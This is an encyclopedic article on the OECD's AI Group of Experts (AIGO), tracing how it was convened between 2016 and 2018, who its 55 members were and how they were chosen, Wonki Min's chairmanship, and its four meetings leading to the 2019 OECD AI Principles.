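# The OECD AI Group of Experts (AIGO): its members and its chair

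## How the OECD decided to convene an AI expert group, 2016 to May 2018

The AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO) was an informal panel of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the internet's technical community. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris that had 36 member countries in 2019, convened the panel in 2018 to work out what international principles for artificial intelligence should contain. Its membership matters because governments used its proposal to draft the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

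### The Council, the committees and the Secretariat

The Council takes the OECD's formal decisions. Ambassadors of the member countries sit on it with the European Commission, according to the OECD's terms of reference for ONE AI, the expert network that succeeded AIGO. Committees of government delegates do the detailed work below the Council, each in its own policy field, and can set up working parties or temporary expert groups to help. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), an outside body that takes part in the OECD's work, counts about 250 committees, working parties and temporary groups, which bring together some 40,000 senior officials a year.

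The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) was responsible for AI at the OECD. The OECD Council created its predecessor, the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy, in April 1982, and the committee has been called the Digital Policy Committee since 2024. CDEP had working parties on security and privacy, on communication networks and on measurement, but none on AI until 2022. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, writes the background papers and organises the events. Its digital policy staff worked in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, then led by Andrew Wyckoff.

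OECD committees work by consensus, often towards a Recommendation. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's Privacy Guidelines are also non-binding, yet CSISAC ranks them among the main references in their field since the 1980s. People on several sides of the AI discussion would hold them up as the model to follow.

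### The four recognised stakeholder bodies

Governments control this process, but four outside bodies have a recognised role in the OECD's digital work. The oldest is the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents organised labour and says it has 59 affiliated national union centres in 32 OECD countries. It began in 1948 as the union advisory committee to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, and continued when the OECD was founded in 1961. The unions had lobbied for this. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, American diplomats reported on a meeting of 6 December 1960 between the future OECD's leadership and George Meany, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO. Meany's side wanted a high-level consultative arrangement. The unions expected to form their own committee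 and then ask for accreditation, and they were open to occasional joint meetings with an equivalent body for management.

The equivalent body for business, Business at OECD, was founded in 1962 and is still known as BIAC, from its older name, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee. It represents companies and employers and has had official recognition since its founding, according to the civil society network OECD Watch. For many years these two bodies were the OECD's main channel to the world outside government, as the OECD acknowledged on a web page archived in January 2009. That left privacy advocates and the engineers who run the internet without a recognised body of their own.

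Civil society and the technical community each gained a formal advisory body after a ministerial meeting on the future of the internet economy, held in Seoul in June 2008. The OECD had asked the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, to coordinate the technical community's part in the preparations. At the close of the meeting, Secretary-General Angel Gurría recommended that the OECD begin to formalise the participation of both groups. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group with a seat on CSISAC's steering committee, CDEP's predecessor accepted two proposals that December. One, from the technical community, created the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), and the other, from a coalition of civil society groups called the Public Voice, created CSISAC. The Council recognised ITAC on 15 January 2009. According to ITAC, the Council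 also gave CDEP's predecessor new terms of reference on that occasion, which called on it to work with business, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community.

ITAC represents the people who build and run the internet's technical systems, and CSISAC represents non-governmental organisations and individual advocates. CSISAC members must endorse a civil society declaration made in Seoul and must not represent a business, a technical organisation or a government body.

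Recognised groups did not necessarily carry equal weight. The OECD's *Summary Record of the 55th Session* (2008), from the committee meeting that followed the Seoul ministerial, lists 14 participants under BIAC, including people from Oracle, AT&T, Google and Deutsche Telekom. The largest national delegations, from Korea and the United States, had seven each. Attendance may have been unusual because the meeting came right after a ministerial conference, but the figures give an idea of the resources business could bring.

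Recognition gives all four bodies a voice in the committee's deliberations, and they can nominate people to its expert groups. CSISAC describes CDEP as made up of member states and stakeholders, while the OECD describes it as a committee of delegates from member countries and partners. Either way, the Council adopts the text, and no stakeholder body sits on the Council.

### The Technology Foresight Forum, November 2016

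AI came onto CDEP's agenda through the Technology Foresight Forum. Roughly every two years, the committee picked a new technology and invited outside speakers to explain it at the forum. Earlier forums had covered cloud computing, big data and the internet of things. The member countries chose AI for 2016, with strong support from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, according to the event page for the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016*.

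Japan had been pushing the subject for months. In April 2016 it hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology in Takamatsu, where its minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that governments convene stakeholders and formulate principles for AI development. Japan brought eight draft principles, modelled on the OECD's Privacy Guidelines: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Four of those words (transparency, security, safety and accountability) also appear in the headings of the 2019 Principles. This is a reason for caution about how much AIGO invented, since some of the vocabulary was in circulation two years before the group existed.

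The forum lasted half a day and took place in Paris on 17 November 2016. Hirano (2016), in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, told a Japanese government panel that there was standing room only, although the event reportedly usually had empty seats. Four of the eleven speakers from outside the OECD worked for IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and three, including Hirano, came from Japanese universities or the Japanese government. The programme included no trade unionists and no one representing CSISAC.

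Even so, the discussion went well beyond commercial uses. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) records worries about inequality, about a few companies controlling the technology, and about decisions that nobody can explain. Some speakers wanted international guidelines even if these delayed products, and some suggested that governments might have to prohibit certain applications, such as autonomous weapons. Participants also encouraged the OECD to write general guidelines on AI.

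Anne Carblanc, who headed the Secretariat's digital economy division, closed the day with a timetable. The OECD would do analytical work in 2017 and hold a discussion with all stakeholders that September. Then, if CDEP's members agreed, it could consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. The Secretariat had therefore named a Recommendation, the instrument eventually used, a year and a half before the committee agreed to set up an expert group. The steps followed in the order Carblanc gave, but the discussion came a month late and the draft about a year late.

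### The Paris conference, October 2017

In the meantime, a G7 declaration gave the OECD a mandate on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an OECD article that the International Social Security Association (ISSA) reposted. The article also describes Japan as a strong voice for a dialogue with all stakeholders.

The promised discussion became a two-day conference in Paris, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", held on 26 and 27 October 2017 with more than 40 speakers. The OECD's summary, *AI*, reported broad agreement that AI's rapid development called for national and international policy frameworks, and that these should engage all stakeholders. Unlike the previous year's forum, the conference included speakers from all four stakeholder bodies, in its closing session.

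The fullest account of that session comes from one of the participants. According to CSISAC (2017), its representative Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, urged the OECD to develop a comprehensive policy framework for AI along the lines of the Privacy Guidelines. He argued that democratic accountability requires algorithmic transparency, meaning openness about how automated systems reach their results. Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC wanted people to keep control of AI's development and raised the issues of market concentration and data ownership. ITAC saw a use for standards and certification, and warned that open access might not always be possible. CSISAC's report is partisan, written to show civil society's influence. It omits what BIAC said and does not establish how business received the idea of a framework.

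Stakeholder labels could be loose. In the same report, CSISAC credited two other speakers with putting forward civil society views: Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, and Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' association. But at an OECD event in 2020, another IEEE official, Clara Neppel, spoke for the technical community's committee. Any count of seats by stakeholder group therefore depends on how cases like IEEE are classified.

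Douglas Frantz, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, said the conference showed a "consensus on the need for a broad base conversation with many stakeholders". CSISAC welcomed this and urged civil society groups to attend CDEP's next meetings. TUAC published a first list of priorities in November 2017. In December, the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a session with the conference's title and theme at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations gathering on internet policy. CDEP's new chair, Wonki Min of Korea, moderated the session, according to IGF's *AI* (2017).

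### The decision of May 2018

CDEP agreed to form an expert group at its 76th session, held in Paris from 16 to 18 May 2018. The OECD describes the group's task as "to scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The committee wanted a draft Recommendation to follow during 2019.

Each half of that phrase limited the group. Scoping the principles meant settling what they should cover and roughly what they should contain; CDEP was responsible for drafting the legal text afterwards. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written after the group's first meeting, similarly describes the job as contributing to the "scope and content" of the principles. The committee's purpose was to get people both to trust AI and to use it. A group with that brief was unlikely to spend its time on whether some systems should exist at all, although speakers at the 2016 forum had raised the question.

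News of the decision reached the public partly through Korea, whose science minister had attended the session. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, relayed a ministry press release announcing that an expert group led by Min, CDEP's chair, would oversee preparation of the recommendations. These would not be legally binding, but the ministry expected developers to follow them "as a matter of social responsibility" and hoped they would become a major international standard. The site also linked the plan to a controversy over a Korean university's work with an arms manufacturer on AI weapons. The OECD's record of the mandate does not mention weapons, so the site appears to have added that link itself.

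The Secretariat was less confident than the ministry about a Council Recommendation. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), the slides two Secretariat officials used to brief members of parliament that October, still put a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI". The slides listed three layers of principles for the group to scope: general values such as transparency and accountability, operational principles for designing and running AI systems, and principles for government policy. They also confirmed that delegations nominated experts and the Secretariat invited others.

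### What "informal" meant

AIGO was an informal group. The clearest explanation of what that means at the OECD is in the later terms of reference for ONE AI, AIGO's successor network. Under those terms, an expert group is not an official OECD body, and its participants do not represent the OECD, take official decisions or issue official guidance on the organisation's behalf. The OECD wrote these rules for ONE AI, so they are not direct evidence of what AIGO's members were told in 2018. But the same document also calls the 2018 group informal and describes its product as a scoping proposal.

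CDEP would therefore develop a draft from the proposal, consult other OECD bodies and approve the result, and the Council would adopt it. Government delegates could rewrite or drop anything the experts had put forward, and an expert from a union or a company had no formal means of stopping them. But the group had the advantage of writing the first proposal. Delegates who start from an existing proposal tend to argue about its wording and leave its structure alone, and many of the experts owed their seats to the same delegations that would take up the draft.

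It is harder to say how much of the proposal survived, and the OECD describes its influence in different ways. The OECD (2020) states that AIGO's proposal "formed the basis for" the Principles. In the abstract of the group's published deliberations, the OECD says more modestly that the work "informed" the draft Recommendation. The official background to the Recommendation describes CDEP as "drawing on" the group's final document. All three descriptions are compatible with a large influence, but they don't specify its extent.

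## Who the 55 members were and how they were chosen

AIGO had 55 members. Of these, 42 were nominated by a delegation from a national government, the European Commission or one of the four recognised stakeholder bodies. The Secretariat invited the other 13.

### Nomination and invitation

Governments and stakeholder bodies picked their own people. The Secretariat invited others to fill the gaps, because universities and other international organisations have no recognised advisory body at the OECD. An academic could therefore join only if a government nominated them or the Secretariat invited them. The OECD's *About AIGO*, which describes today's arrangements, says the Secretariat makes such invitations for balance, looking for complementary expertise and considering stakeholder group, gender and region. The Secretariat may have had the same aims in 2018, but the OECD doesn't appear to have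 published any from that time.

Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, an American research and advocacy group, took the second route. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) thanked the OECD for inviting her organisation "to represent civil society" in the expert group, and CSISAC for helping her attend CDEP's meetings. She therefore represented civil society in AIGO without holding a CSISAC seat, so counting only CSISAC nominees understates civil society's presence.

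The Secretariat may have invited more experts over time. After the first meeting, in September 2018, TUAC wrote of "a handful of invited experts", but the final list has 13, almost a quarter of the group. TUAC may instead have been speaking loosely, and the OECD published no joining dates that would settle the question.

The OECD also seems to have published no quota or selection criterion for AIGO. In its official background to the Recommendation, it mentions only "over 50 experts from different disciplines and different sectors" and names the sectors. Written limits came later, for the successor network. Its 2024 terms of reference allow each member country and each stakeholder body up to two members per expert group, and any further nominees sit as observers. Korea, the United States and BIAC each had more than two members in AIGO. The later limits are fairly soft, since observers take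 part much as members do, but they set a norm. AIGO's balance resulted from how many people each delegation put forward and whom the Secretariat added.

### The count by nominating body

The OECD lists each member with a job title, an employer and a nominating delegation. The totals below come from a recount of that list, and the number of women is based on the printed "Mr" and "Ms".

| Nominating body | Members | Of whom women |
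|---|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 | 8 |
| European Commission | 2 | 1 |
| BIAC (business) | 4 | 1 |
| TUAC (trade unions) | 2 | 2 |
| CSISAC (civil society) | 2 | 0 |
| ITAC (technical community) | 1 | 0 |
| Secretariat (invited experts) | 13 | 3 |
| **Total** | **55** | **15** |

Governments and the Commission chose 33 of the 55 members, or 60%. The Secretariat chose the next largest number, more than the nine chosen by the four stakeholder bodies combined.

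BIAC's four nominees came from large American technology companies: Barry O'Brien of IBM, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, Ludovic Péran of Google and Norberto Andrade of Facebook. Going by their job titles, all four worked on public policy or government relations rather than on building AI systems. The OECD's biography *Barry O'Brien* places him in "the group that drafted the OECD's 2019 AI Recommendation". This overstates AIGO's role, since CDEP was responsible for the legal text.

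TUAC nominated Anna Byhovskaya from its own staff and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. CSISAC nominated Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and its own secretary, Suso Baleato. ITAC's only nominee was Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE. Rotenberg, Byhovskaya and Karachalios, a third of the stakeholder bodies' nominees, had already spoken at the OECD's Paris conference in 2017.

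The 13 invited experts were a more mixed group:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society; Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, France's national computer science institute.
- **AI developers and other technology firms:** Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jason Stanley of the Canadian company Element AI, Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories Israel, and Michel Morvan of the French firm Cosmo Tech and the research institute IRT SystemX.
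- **Civil society:** Dixon, and Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the AI Initiative.
- **International organisations:** Moez Chakchouk of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

Six of the 13 worked for American organisations, four of them at Harvard and MIT. None worked for an organisation based in Africa, Latin America or East Asia, so the invitations added little regional balance.

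The invited experts did little for the balance between men and women either. Women were 15 of the 55 members (27%), including 12 of the 42 nominees (29%) and 3 of the 13 invited experts (23%), though the numbers are too small for that difference to mean much. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) put the share of women in that later group at about a third, and the OECD said it would try to raise it. Michael Schönstein, Germany's member of AIGO, was one of the later group's three co-chairs.

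### The countries present and absent

Korea and the United States had three members each. Australia, France, Japan and Russia had two, and 17 other countries had one.

| Country | Members and their employers |
|---|---|
| Australia | Tim Bradley and Alex Cooke (Department of Industry, Innovation and Science) |
| Canada | Elissa Strome (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) |
| Denmark | Lars Rugholm Nielsen (Danish Business Authority) |
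| Finland | Antti Eskola (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment) |
| France | Christel Fiorina (economy and finance ministry); Bertrand Pailhes (Prime Minister's digital service) |
| Germany | Michael Schönstein (Ministry for Labour and Social Affairs) |
| Hungary | András Hlács (Permanent Delegation to the OECD) |
| Japan | Osamu Sudoh (University of Tokyo); Susumu Hirano (Chuo University) |
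| Korea | Wonki Min, chair, and Chungwon Lee (Ministry of Science and ICT); Seongtak Oh (National Information Society Agency) |
| Mexico | Javier Juárez Mojica (Federal Telecommunications Institute) |
| Netherlands | Wim Rullens (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate) |
| New Zealand | Olivia Erdélyi (University of Canterbury) |
| Poland | Robert Kroplewski (representative of the digitalisation minister) |
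| Russia | Andrey Ignatyev (Ministry of Economic Development); Konstantin Vishnevskiy (HSE, a university in Moscow) |
| Singapore | Xinrong Yang (Infocomm Media Development Authority) |
| Slovak Republic | Michal Cíž (Deputy Prime Minister's Office for Investments and Informatization) |
| Slovenia | Marko Grobelnik (Jožef Stefan Institute) |
| Sweden | Helena Hånell McKelvey (Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation) |
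| Switzerland | Livia Walpen (Federal Office of Communications) |
| Türkiye | Ezgi Bener (Scientific and Technological Research Council) |
| United Arab Emirates | Cyrus Hodes (Ministry for AI) |
| United Kingdom | Edward Teather (Office for Artificial Intelligence) |
| United States | Adam Murray (Department of State); Fiona Alexander (Department of Commerce); Jim Kurose (National Science Foundation) |

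The European Commission's two members, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, sat alongside these national nominees.

Some national nominees ran their country's AI programme. Pailhes coordinated the French AI strategy and Strome directed the Canadian one, while Kurose was also assistant director for AI at the White House science office. Others were diplomats or general policy officials, who were called experts partly because they held a seat in the group. Most of the officials came from ministries and agencies for the economy, industry or communications. Schönstein, from a labour ministry, was an exception, and nobody came from a ministry of justice or defence.

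Twenty of the 23 countries belonged to the OECD. The other three were Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. This is probably why the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* describes Gasser and Budish as working alongside "representatives of 20 governments". The phrase is imprecise, because the nominees of Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Slovenia were all researchers. The World Government Summit's *AIGO Expert Group Meeting in partnership with OECD*, a notice for the group's last meeting in Dubai, also mentions experts from OECD member countries but not those from non-members, although the UAE was the host.

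Sixteen of the OECD's 36 members had no nominee on the list: Austria, Belgium, Chile, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal and Spain. Italy was the only G7 country among them. Twelve of the 16 belonged to the European Union, and some may have left the matter to the Commission, though no published statement confirms this. The group did include people working in Ireland (O'Brien at IBM) and Israel (Mimran at Telekom Innovation Laboratories), but neither held a government seat. Neither China, India nor any country in Africa or South America had an expert in the group.

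Countries could support the Principles without having an expert in AIGO. The OECD (2019) announced in May that its 36 members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) had signed up to them. None of those six had a member in the group. In total, 22 of the first 42 adherents had no nominee in the group that helped to scope the Principles. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had nominated experts but were not among the 42. OECD members without a nominee could object in CDEP and the Council.

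### The count by employer

Sorting the members by where they worked gives a somewhat different picture.

| Employer | Nominees of governments and the Commission | Nominees of stakeholder bodies | Invited experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government or public agency | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| University or research institute | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Civil society organisation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
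| International or European body | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Trade union body | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Technical body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** | **9** | **13** | **55** |

Governments and the Commission filled 60% of the seats, but national officials and Commission staff made up 27 of the 55 members, just under half. The second share is lower because some governments nominated researchers: Sudoh, Hirano, Erdélyi, Grobelnik, Strome and Vishnevskiy.

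An academic employer doesn't necessarily make someone independent of the government that nominated them. Hirano had represented Japan's side of the discussion at the OECD's 2016 forum and reported back to a government panel. *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025), a membership list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows Sudoh as chair and Hirano as vice-chair of the ministry's advisory council on AI. The list dates from seven years after AIGO began, but together with Hirano's earlier role it suggests a long working relationship with the government. For the two Japanese members, at least, the nominating body probably matters more than the employer.

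Business gains the most when members are counted by employer rather than by who nominated them. BIAC nominated four people, but nine worked for companies, because the Secretariat had invited Clark, Harding, Stanley, Mimran and Morvan itself. Google had one BIAC seat and was also linked to the group through DeepMind, which belonged to the same parent company, Alphabet. Four is the right figure for the seats BIAC controlled, while nine is better for the number of members whose employers had a commercial interest in AI. A stricter count would be seven, because OpenAI was still a non-profit while AIGO was meeting and Morvan could equally count as a researcher.

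The Secretariat also invited two people from civil society, bringing that group to four. It invited nobody from the unions or the technical community, so labour still had two of the 55 members.

Several other classifications are debatable. Kurose, Oh and Bener worked for public research or technology agencies, and Strome's institute ran a programme for the Canadian government. Reclassifying any of them would change the totals by one or two, but not the order of the three largest groups.

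### How reliable the list is

The OECD's list is the best evidence of who belonged to AIGO, but it was compiled after the work was over, to thank the participants, and was edited later. It uses the spelling "Türkiye", which the Turkish government asked international organisations to adopt in 2022. The official background to the Recommendation links to an older membership file.

The list also contains errors. The most misleading one is in the entries for Péran and Andrade, which list "BIAC" in place of their employers and leave the column for the nominating delegation blank. A reader who counts business nominees by the delegation column will find two instead of four.

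Other sources help identify the missing firms. After a CDEP meeting in July 2019, the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had taken part in the group. O'Brien and Nguyen came from IBM and Microsoft. CogX's *Norberto Andrade* and IE University's *Norberto Andrade on Policy, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Facebook* both list Andrade as Facebook's Privacy and Public Policy Manager, the same job title he has on the OECD's list. A later profile, OECD's *Norberto Andrade*, has him at Meta, Facebook's new name. That leaves Google for Péran, and his conference biography, R.AI.SE Summit's *Ludovic Peran*, describes him as a Google employee and former member of the OECD's AI expert group.

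Some job titles also look wrong. Gasser is listed as "Director, Technology Policy Group", which is also Nguyen's title at Microsoft. The Berkman Klein Center called Gasser its Executive Director, so the OECD's staff probably copied the title from the wrong row. Budish is listed as a "Senior Researcher" but appears as Assistant Director for Research on his centre's website, though he may have changed jobs. The French version, the OECD's *Liste des participants au groupe d'experts de l'OCDE sur l'IA (ONE AI)*, uses the name of the network that began only in 2020. It repeats the English version's names and misprints, so it isn't an independent check.

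These faults affect the count by employer more than the count by nominating body. Apart from the two misplaced BIAC entries, every member is listed with a delegation or as an "invited expert". The total of 55 is consistent with the OECD's statements at the time that the group had more than 50 members. The list does not record attendance, so it does not show how active each member was.

The OECD separately thanks 17 more people, nine for contributions to AIGO as a whole and eight for work in its subgroups. They include Kelly Ross of the AFL-CIO and government officials from Germany, Japan, the Slovak Republic, Slovenia and Switzerland. Four came from IEEE or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so technical standards had a larger part in the work than one would expect from ITAC's single seat. One entry lists a "Doug Franz" as a consultative expert and gives no employer.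 This may be Douglas Frantz, who was the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General at the time of the 2017 conference. Counting these 17 would bring the number of participants to 72, including 18 women, but would add no countries to the 23 that had nominated members.

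## Wonki Min as chair and the four meetings, September 2018 to February 2019

Wonki Min of Korea, listed first among AIGO's members by the OECD, chaired the group. He was also vice-minister at Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) and chair of CDEP, so he led both the experts and the committee of government delegates that would decide what to do with their proposal.

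### Min's career and Korea's hopes

Min came from government and international telecommunications policy. He chaired the Council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference, according to *Wonki Min*, a biography from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. The conference is the ITU's highest body, where member states agree on policy and elect the agency's leaders. Min therefore had experience getting governments to agree on a text, which was probably more useful to CDEP than a background in AI research.

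Min was chair of CDEP by December 2017, but it is less clear when he became vice-minister. When Korea's science ministry announced in May 2018 that he would head the expert group, OpenGov Asia identified him only as CDEP's current chairman. The OECD's list, compiled after the group had finished, gives him both titles. He probably became vice-minister in between, since the ministry would very likely have mentioned that the new chair was its own vice-minister. This is weak evidence, because OpenGov Asia may have shortened the press release. If the order is right, Min was given the AIGO chair as chair of CDEP, before he became vice-minister.

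As vice-minister, Min led work on Korea's strategies for AI and 5G mobile networks. He had left the post by June 2020, when Jo's *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium* called him a former vice-minister. ITIF also lists him as a former ambassador for science, technology and innovation and a former president of SUNY Korea, the Korean campus of the State University of New York. He then became an invited professor at the AI graduate school of KAIST, a Korean science and technology university.

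In May 2018, Korea expected the chairmanship to give it an important role in writing the recommendations and to help it form later international norms on AI, according to OpenGov Asia. Min was the first Korean to chair an OECD committee, according to Hwang in *Dr. Jang Yong-seok Appointed Chair of OECD Science and Technology Policy Committee*. A second Korean won a chair in November 2020, when Hwang counted 36 such committees.

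Korean officials later treated the chairmanship as a national achievement. At a 2021 event that the Korean government funded, Korea's Vice Minister Cho was "proud to say that Korea played an important role" in developing the Principles, including by chairing CDEP and the expert group (OECD, 2022). Jo likewise credited Min with leading the adoption of the Recommendation. Both statements rely on the offices Min held and don't describe what he did in them.

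### One chair for the experts and the governments

Min chaired both the experts in AIGO and the delegates in CDEP, which received AIGO's proposal, so he was responsible for the text at both stages. CDEP works by consensus, so he could not impose a text on it. But a chair usually has a large say over the agenda and sums up what a meeting has agreed, and Min could do this in both groups. The arrangement can be read in two ways, though both are inferences from the structure and no participant appears to have offered either in public.

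Min's double role may have given the work continuity. He knew what the delegates were likely to accept and could warn the experts early about ideas that would fail. He could also explain the experts' choices to the delegates. CDEP approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after AIGO's last session, which is consistent with this reading. However, the delegates also had a deadline, because the Council was due to meet at ministerial level in May.

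The other reading is that the double role made the experts less independent of the governments. An outside chair could have defended the experts' text when delegates wanted to weaken it. Min had to produce something the delegates would adopt, and his own ministry had said publicly that it hoped to shape the result. Experts with more demanding ideas may have held back, or Min may have told them that governments would not agree.

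The second concern is less serious because AIGO already had little independence from governments. Governments and the European Commission had chosen 60% of its members. Min's double role reduced that independence further.

### Paris, September and November 2018

The OECD announced the group on 13 September 2018, according to the references in Clarke (2019), *AI society*, an article in the OECD's magazine. The experts held their first meeting in Paris on 24 and 25 September. TUAC, whose two nominees both took part, reported that the principles were expected to cover democratic and social values, the operation of AI systems, and government policy. The slides by Perset and Nishigata had the same three layers on 10 October, so the structure was in place within about two weeks of the first meeting. It may be older, because TUAC described it as an expectation and not as something the experts had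 decided.

The adopted Recommendation has two layers instead of three, with five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. Much of the operational material ended up in the definitions and in the principle on robustness, security and safety, which calls for risk management at every phase of a system's life. Either the experts or the delegates could have made this change.

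According to TUAC's report, the union members complained at the outset that many policy proposals on AI's social effects went no further than education and training, while collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition were "not on the radar" in some debates. They also wanted mandatory testing of AI systems and a rule that people remain in command. The OECD's 2019 text calls for a "fair transition" for workers through social dialogue (talks among employers, unions and governments) and lists labour rights among the values to respect, but it does not mention collective bargaining or transition funds. The unions got part of what they had asked for. They may have won this in AIGO or later in CDEP, where TUAC also had a voice.

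The second meeting took place at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 12 November 2018, seven weeks after the first, and by then the group had draft principles to look at. This comes from a Chuo University news item, *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019). One of Japan's two members taught at the university, and the other was about to join it.

At the meeting, Susumu Hirano and Osamu Sudoh presented the Japanese communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines on AI research and development and its summer 2018 draft principles on using AI. They also reported on a Cabinet Office study group that was preparing principles for "human-centric" AI. Sudoh had chaired both the ministry's conference and the Cabinet Office group. The two men pressed AIGO to reflect these texts in its draft, and Chuo University called the result "a great success", with members from other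 countries recognising Japan's contribution.

Chuo University is likely to be generous when reporting on its own professors, and its account does not identify any sentence that AIGO took from Japan. Slides from JPNIC (2025), Japan's internet registry, also show the Japanese texts as an input to AIGO, but they too give a Japanese point of view. The slides date the Cabinet Office principles to March 2019, a month after AIGO's last meeting, so the experts could have used only a draft of those principles. Chuo University's account still shows that the two Japanese members saw themselves as attending on Japan's behalf, to promote their government's proposals.

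A week later, on 19 November, Marc Rotenberg of CSISAC addressed a different OECD body, the Global Strategy Group, in Paris. He named two "red lines" for civil society: the public must be able to take part in making AI policy, and guidelines must protect democratic values and human rights from the start (Rotenberg, 2018, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*). He also promoted the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 50 non-governmental organisations had endorsed. Their most important recommendation, in his view, was a ban on "unitary scoring", in which a government gives each person a single general score. The 2019 Recommendation protects human rights and democratic values in general terms but bans no use of AI. Rotenberg did not tell the Global Strategy Group whether he had proposed the ban in AIGO, so it is unclear whether the experts rejected it or never discussed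 it.

### Cambridge and Dubai, January and February 2019

MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative hosted the third meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*, a notice from Pam Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, gave the dates as 15 to 17 January 2019. MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future* described a two-day OECD meeting held alongside the MIT AI Policy Congress, a public conference on 15 January. The two accounts agree if the congress took up the first day and AIGO met on the other two.

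During the visit, the OECD's experts trained and tested a neural network in a half-day session under Hal Abelson, an MIT professor of computer science. The organisers evidently thought some members would benefit from an introduction, which is understandable in a group with many diplomats and general policy officials.

According to *AI Policy Congress*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), AIGO members also presented their draft principles to people attending the congress and planned to release a final version in Dubai the following month. The 25 speakers included two former White House chiefs of staff, industry and civil society leaders, and prominent researchers. The CSAIL article did not report how the audience responded to the draft. The Michael Dukakis Institute, summarising a *New York Times* article, wrote that the policymakers at the event agreed that AI should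 be allowed to flourish. This account is second-hand and the gathering was mixed, but the reported view fits AIGO's instructions to promote the adoption of AI as well as trust in it.

The fourth and last meeting took place in Dubai in February, at the annual World Government Summit. The United Arab Emirates' ministry for AI, where AIGO member Cyrus Hodes was an adviser, hosted the meeting.

The experts had a final document to pass to CDEP by the end of the Dubai meeting. The OECD spoke of their task as "scoping", but the World Privacy Forum's *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* described it more ambitiously, as preparing "an initial draft of multinational consensus principles". The draft principles that existed in November and January support this description, since they show that the experts were writing principles as well as choosing topics for them.

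Some members kept arguing for their positions after the text had left the group. Dixon represented civil society in CDEP as it reviewed the proposal. At another Paris conference on 11 March, three days before CDEP's special meeting, Rotenberg urged the OECD to adopt a bold framework that would protect fundamental rights, according to his own organisation, EPIC (2019).

### The two subgroups

AIGO had two subgroups for technical questions. Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico and Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia co-moderated the one on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the United States and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA co-moderated the one on the AI system lifecycle, the stages from planning a system to running it.

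Governments had nominated three of these four moderators, and the Secretariat had invited the fourth, Boujemaa. None came from business, the unions, civil society or the technical community's committee. The OECD thanks eight outside experts for helping the subgroups, including Michael Witbrock of IBM's AI research arm, John Shawe-Taylor of University College London, and Wael Diab, who chaired ISO's AI committee. None of the eight came from a trade union or a digital rights group.

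In November 2019 the OECD published *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, a paper on AIGO's deliberations. Its abstract singles out two results, both on the subgroups' subjects: a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle.

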